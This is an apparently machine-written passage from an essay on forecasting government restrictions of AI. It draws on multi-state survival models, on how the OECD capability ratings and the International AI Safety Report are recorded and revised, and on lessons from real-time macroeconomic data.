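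The hardest case is an attribute that the outcome alters. John Kalbfleisch and Ross Prentice, in their textbook on survival data, separate *external* attributes from *internal* ones. An external attribute, such as the calendar, follows the same path whether or not the event happens. An internal attribute, such as blood pressure, depends on the person being studied. *Bootstrapping complex time‐to‐event data without individual patient data* quotes their description of an internal attribute as one that "requires survival of the individual for its existence". A blood pressure reading from year five shows that the patient was alive in year five. A doctor therefore can't calculate a patient's chance of surviving ten years by assuming ten years of readings, because those readings would already imply that the patient survived.

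How widely AI models spread is internal in much the same way. If governments restrict the release of models in 2029, fewer copies will circulate in 2032. A forecaster who projects from today's trend that capable models will be everywhere in 2032, and uses that to estimate the chance of restrictions, has already assumed that no restrictions came before then. Unlike a dead patient's blood pressure, the spread of models still has a value after the event, but the event changes it.

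A forecast can predict the attribute and the outcome together by defining a set of states and the chance of moving between them each year. *The R package ebmstate for disease progression analysis* (2022) illustrates this with transplant patients. The model has separate states for alive without a transplant, alive with one, and dead, rather than only alive and dead.

For AI, the states could be "a few companies hold the best models", "copies are widespread" and "governments have restricted release". Suppose that each year, while a few companies hold the models, there is a 20 percent chance that copies become widespread and a 6 percent chance that governments act first. Once copies are widespread, the yearly chance of restrictions falls to 2 percent because they would achieve less. These numbers are invented, but the calculation then needs no outside forecast of how far models will spread:

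- Governments restrict release within ten years in 31 percent of futures. Freezing AI in its first state would give 46 percent, and assuming widespread copies from the start would give 18 percent.
- Copies become widespread before any restriction in 73 percent of futures.
- Among futures that still have no restriction after ten years, copies are widespread in 93 percent.

A trend projected from years without restrictions is like the 93 percent. It is correct if governments never impose restrictions, but too high for a forecast that has to allow for the possibility that they will.

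Companies complicate this further by acting before governments do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, forecasters disagreed about whether Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model made government action more or less likely. Some took it as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in soon, while others argued that voluntary restraint would take the place of government action. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting a release, because the models were already out, but it could still limit their spread. A forecasting model with only "restricted" and "unrestricted" states could not represent it.

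Scenarios can have the same problem. If AI is cheap to copy in 2035, that may be partly because restrictions failed, and a forecast conditional on that scenario would then be biased toward failure. It is safer to define a scenario by something the outcome can't affect, such as the state of the technology shortly before governments decide. The computing power needed to train a dangerous model is also a better basis than the number of people who have a copy.

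### With only a handful of past cases

Forecasts based on historical comparison usually use between four and twenty past technologies, which is too few to estimate b, refit a model at several landmarks, or learn how often technologies move between states. Scenario averaging suits such a small record best, because it needs no more past cases than a single forecast does and makes the guesses about AI explicit. Two or three scenarios are probably enough, since each additional one requires guessing another probability that can't be estimated from the past cases.

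Within a scenario, a distribution is worth adding for an attribute that is both uncertain and influential. In the restrictions example, those attributes are assets and barriers. Adding one for dual use would take more work and barely change the forecast, because the value for dual use is unlikely to change.

The hazard formula is still useful when timing matters, as long as the forecaster presents b as an assumption and tries several values. In the training cap example, the ten-year chance is 18 percent if verification makes no difference, 28 percent if it doubles the hazard and 36 percent if it triples it. Four past cases can't show which is right, so an honest forecaster would give all three.

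## When should a coding be redone, and how can anyone tell whether that helped?

Even if a forecast allows for change in advance, someone eventually has to replace the old value when AI changes. That is difficult if nobody knows what the old value described. For example, a coder who wants to update Allen and Chan's "potentially low" cost can't tell which of the systems they discussed to price again.

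### What to record

Each coding needs at least six entries: the value, the target, the as-of date, the coder, the evidence, and an event that should prompt a revision. The table shows these entries for one rating from the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, which rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities. Level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the ability. The first five entries come from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, and the last is an example of what a coder might add.

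| Entry | Problem solving |
|---|---|
| Value | Level 2 of 5 |
| Target | The most advanced AI of any type, including language models and narrow programs that follow logical rules |
| As-of date | November 2024 |
| Coder | The OECD's expert group |
| Evidence | Rule-following programs beat people in narrow fields such as logistics planning. Language models meet some level 3 requirements but are too unreliable, and the experts thought this was still true of a preview of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. |
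| Event that should prompt a revision | A newer reasoning model reliably does most of what level 3 describes |

That event may have happened before the rating appeared. The OECD named o3, a more advanced reasoning model, as one that might deserve a different judgment. OpenAI published its safety documentation for o3 in April 2025, two months before the OECD published the indicators.

The target entry also keeps readers from mistaking ratings of different systems for a profile of one. The OECD gave AI a 3 for creativity because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, and considered language models typical of level 2 on that scale. Its 3 for language describes models such as GPT-4o. No system that had been built fit all nine ratings.

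Coders should also write down the rule they use to assign a value. In the overview, the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, but OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. The experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language, and chose 3 because the models met most of the description. Under the stricter rule, they would probably have chosen 2. If the five levels are converted to scores from 0 to 1, choosing 2 instead of 3 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.25 with no change in the technology.

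### Why economists keep old figures

When a coder revises a value, the old one should stay on file. Economists have good reason to keep old figures too, because governments keep revising their statistics. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, reconstructed what American economic data looked like in the middle of every quarter from November 1965 onward. The snapshot, or vintage, for August 1968 contains the figures that a forecaster had on the 15th of that month. Saving copies at the time would have been much easier than collecting the data later, which had taken eight years by the time they wrote, partly because old publications often gave no date for a revision.

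Revisions can be large. American business investment grew 5.7 percent a year in the first half of the 1990s according to the 1995 vintage of the data, but only 2.7 percent a year according to the 1999 vintage. Most of the difference came from a new method of adjusting for prices, which affected computers particularly strongly.

A researcher who tests an old forecasting method on revised figures gives it information that forecasters didn't yet have. Croushore and Stark cite a 1991 study by Diebold and Rudebusch of the index of leading indicators, a set of statistics meant to signal where the economy is heading. The index predicted industrial production much less accurately with the figures available at the time than with the revised ones.

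Croushore and Stark's own test found a much smaller effect. For each quarter from 1965 on, they used a simple model to forecast growth over the next four quarters, once with the data available at the time and once with the data of August 1999. The typical error was 2.38 percentage points with the original data and 2.40 with the revised data. The two sets of forecasts diverged in some periods, such as 1976, and Croushore and Stark suspected that other models would be more sensitive to revisions. In *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2002), Stark and Croushore warn that errors can look "deceptively lower" when researchers use the latest data.

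The choice of which growth figures to treat as true made more difference. When Croushore and Stark scored the forecasts against the figures published just before the next major revision, instead of the 1999 figures, the errors rose to 2.80 and 2.85. Forecasters of AI should therefore define the outcome at the start and record the definition with the codings. In the restrictions example, changing the meaning of "hold" moved one forecast from 30 to 89 percent.

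### The OECD's ratings after November 2024

The OECD published its indicators as a beta version and planned to update them at the beginning of 2026. A full version was to follow once it had collected feedback and developed a systematic way of updating. In June 2026 the web page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project presented a new measure based on the indicators but no new edition of them. An update may have come out elsewhere or later. If there was none by June 2026, the ratings were 19 months old and nobody could compare them with a second set.

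The new measure estimates how close AI is to the abilities that each occupation requires. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative jobs were closest, and jobs that depend on judgment and social interaction were further away. The abstract of *The OECD AI exposure measure* refers to "current AI systems" without dating the ratings. The ratings are probably those of November 2024, the only ones the OECD seems to have published by then. If so, the measure leaves out most of the progress in reasoning models, and AI may be closer to jobs that require complex decisions than the measure suggests.

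Another OECD paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), uses evidence up to October 2025 but clearly labels its table of indicator ratings as late 2024. The gap affects how to read the paper's scenarios, one of which has AI progress stall at roughly today's level. The length of software task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate grew from 18 minutes to more than two hours in about a year, so a plateau at the late 2024 level would be very different from one at the October 2025 level.

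### Interim updates to the International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the evidence on advanced AI for the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025. By October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues had concluded that a yearly publication could not keep up with the field, and they released a shorter "Key Update" on capabilities and risks (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). A second update, on how developers manage those risks, followed in November (AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

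Several figures went out of date within months. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields. The best AI systems answered about 5 percent correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25 percent by October. However, the effects of AI on total employment and wages were still small. A coder who checks a value and finds it unchanged should keep it and enter a new as-of date, so that readers know someone checked.

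The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. Someone who used the two editions to code AI's overall harm in 2025 and 2026 would be comparing different lists of harms.

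A table that records the length of programming task AI can complete, but not the success rate, can show a decline that did not happen. The October 2025 update gives a length of more than two hours, for tasks that AI completes half the time. The February 2026 edition gives about half an hour, for tasks that AI completes reliably.

### Revising on a schedule or on a trigger

A yearly edition is a scheduled revision, but the first Key Update was closer to a triggered one, because Bengio and colleagues revisited the risks for which substantial new evidence had appeared.

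Recoding on a fixed schedule catches slow changes that never make the news, and forecasters cannot time it to suit their argument. But some attributes need recoding more often than others. Suppose a coder scores cost and autonomy so that each tenfold increase adds 0.2, and thinks a change of 0.1 is worth recording. The cost of frontier training runs, at the 2.5-fold yearly growth measured in 2024, would need a new value about every 15 months. Autonomy, if measured by METR's time horizon, would need one about once a year at the seven-month doubling time that Hobbs and colleagues report, but every six months at the 3.6-month doubling time that METR measured in November 2026. The value for dual use could probably wait several years.

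Triggers, which are events chosen in advance that prompt a recoding, work better for sudden changes. A coder might lower the score for controllable assets if someone trains a near-frontier model on ordinary, scattered computers. The coder should also name an event that would raise the score, such as inspectors showing that they can reliably verify what a data centre is training. Developers announce breakthroughs more readily than disappointments, so a coder who responds only to announcements will tend to move every score in the same direction.

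Someone also has to notice that the trigger has occurred. The OECD planned to survey a panel of experts every month from 2026, filling the gaps between its scheduled updates, partly to learn early when researchers start working on abilities that had been too difficult for AI. A precaution that takes less work is to give every value an expiry date, after which anyone who uses it has to label it as old. If the OECD's ratings had carried expiry dates, readers of the exposure measure would not have to guess how old the ratings are.

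### Does recoding let forecasters pick their precedent?

A critic could object that forecasters who are allowed to recode AI can get whatever answer they want. In the restrictions example, replacing the 2017-style row with the current frontier row raised the forecast from 27 to 59 percent. A forecaster who likes the nuclear comparison could look for reasons to raise the score for barriers to entry, and one who prefers the encryption comparison could emphasize models that anyone can download. Each revision might be defensible, and forecasters would still be arguing about which precedent fits AI, but through their choice of scores.

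Declining to recode is also a choice. Keeping the 2017-style row would give encryption 54 percent of the total weight in 2026, compared with 24 percent under the frontier row. Anyone who froze the coding at 2017 would therefore make encryption the main precedent, perhaps without meaning to.

A better answer is for forecasters to choose the target, scale, review dates and triggers for recoding before they know which way AI will change. They can also have people who don't make the forecast do the coding and commit to new values before anyone runs the formula. This is only a partial safeguard, because a coder who knows the past cases can guess that higher barriers will favour the nuclear precedent. Publishing the forecast from the old codings beside the new one lets readers see how much of the change came from the revision.

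Forecasters can't write recoding rules for changes they haven't imagined. A coder in 2017 probably wouldn't have written a trigger about chip factories, or a rule for splitting the physical-assets attribute in two. When such a change to the coding is needed, the forecaster can at least announce it, recode the past technologies on the new attributes, and run the old version alongside the new one for a few years.

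### A test with frozen codings

Whether recoding improves forecasts is something a researcher could check against events. The test would use the codings that existed in 2017 and 2021 to forecast outcomes that people now know:

1. Someone who has not seen the codings chooses questions that events settled between 2022 and 2026. One could ask whether any government would turn developers' voluntary safety practices into legal duties, which a few had begun to do by February 2026. Another could ask whether developers would observe a voluntary pause on large experiments, which they did not do after the open letter of 2023.
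2. The researcher forecasts every outcome with AI's 2017 codings, as a forecaster who never recoded would have done.
3. The researcher repeats the forecasts with the 2021 codings.
4. As a benchmark, the researcher also uses the plain base rate, which ignores AI's codings altogether.

The method with the smallest average squared error wins.

A fair 2017 forecast should also use only what was known about past cases in 2017, so it could not count the gene-edited babies of 2018 as a failure of restraint. The choice of attributes can also reflect hindsight. Vermeer chose controllable assets as an attribute in 2024, when researchers were already proposing to govern AI through its chips, so a fair 2017 forecast should use Allen and Chan's five dimensions instead. Filling the empty cells for 2017 from memory would introduce the same hindsight that distorts codings of past technologies.

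Even if the 2021 codings did better, the result would still be hard to interpret, because the two sets of codings came from different authors who had different systems in mind. A single panel could code both years using documents from each year and one description of the target system, though its members would know what happened afterward.

Earlier studies cover parts of this question. Green and Armstrong tested whether rated analogies improve forecasts of conflicts, and Croushore and Stark tested whether the vintage of economic data matters. Neither study compares frozen and updated codings of a technology.

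The main obstacle to telling whether recoding helped is having too few outcomes. Suppose the frozen forecast is 27 percent for every question, the recoded forecast is 59 percent, and 59 percent is the true probability. With five independent questions, the frozen forecasts would still score better about one time in three. With 20 questions, that would happen about 7 percent of the time. The researcher would need roughly 75 questions for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

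Outcomes in AI policy are not independent either. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably changed the odds of many laws and agreements at once. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth only this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If questions about AI have a correlation of 0.3, 20 of them provide about as much information as three independent questions, and no number of them provides more than 3.3 independent questions would. A test on AI alone therefore could not show which of two reasonable revision rules is better, though it could expose a very bad set of codings, such as one that gave several unrelated events less than a 5 percent chance before they happened.

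Researchers can get more evidence by testing the codings directly. Allen and Chan's figure of $1 million for powerful capabilities was too low by a factor of 40 for GPT-4, and a coder could check whether extending the cost trend would have come closer. Many attributes are measured every year, so these tests have more data than tests on policy outcomes. They show how fast values go out of date, but a more accurate value for cost doesn't necessarily produce a better forecast about treaties.

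Forecasters could also run the frozen and recoded forecasts on earlier technologies, for instance by coding the internet as of 1985 and again as of 1995. Outcomes from different decades are less likely to share a cause, though hindsight is harder to exclude. Forecasters can avoid hindsight completely only by starting before the outcomes are known. They would save AI's row now, file one forecast that keeps it and another that follows the revision rules, and score both as the questions resolve.
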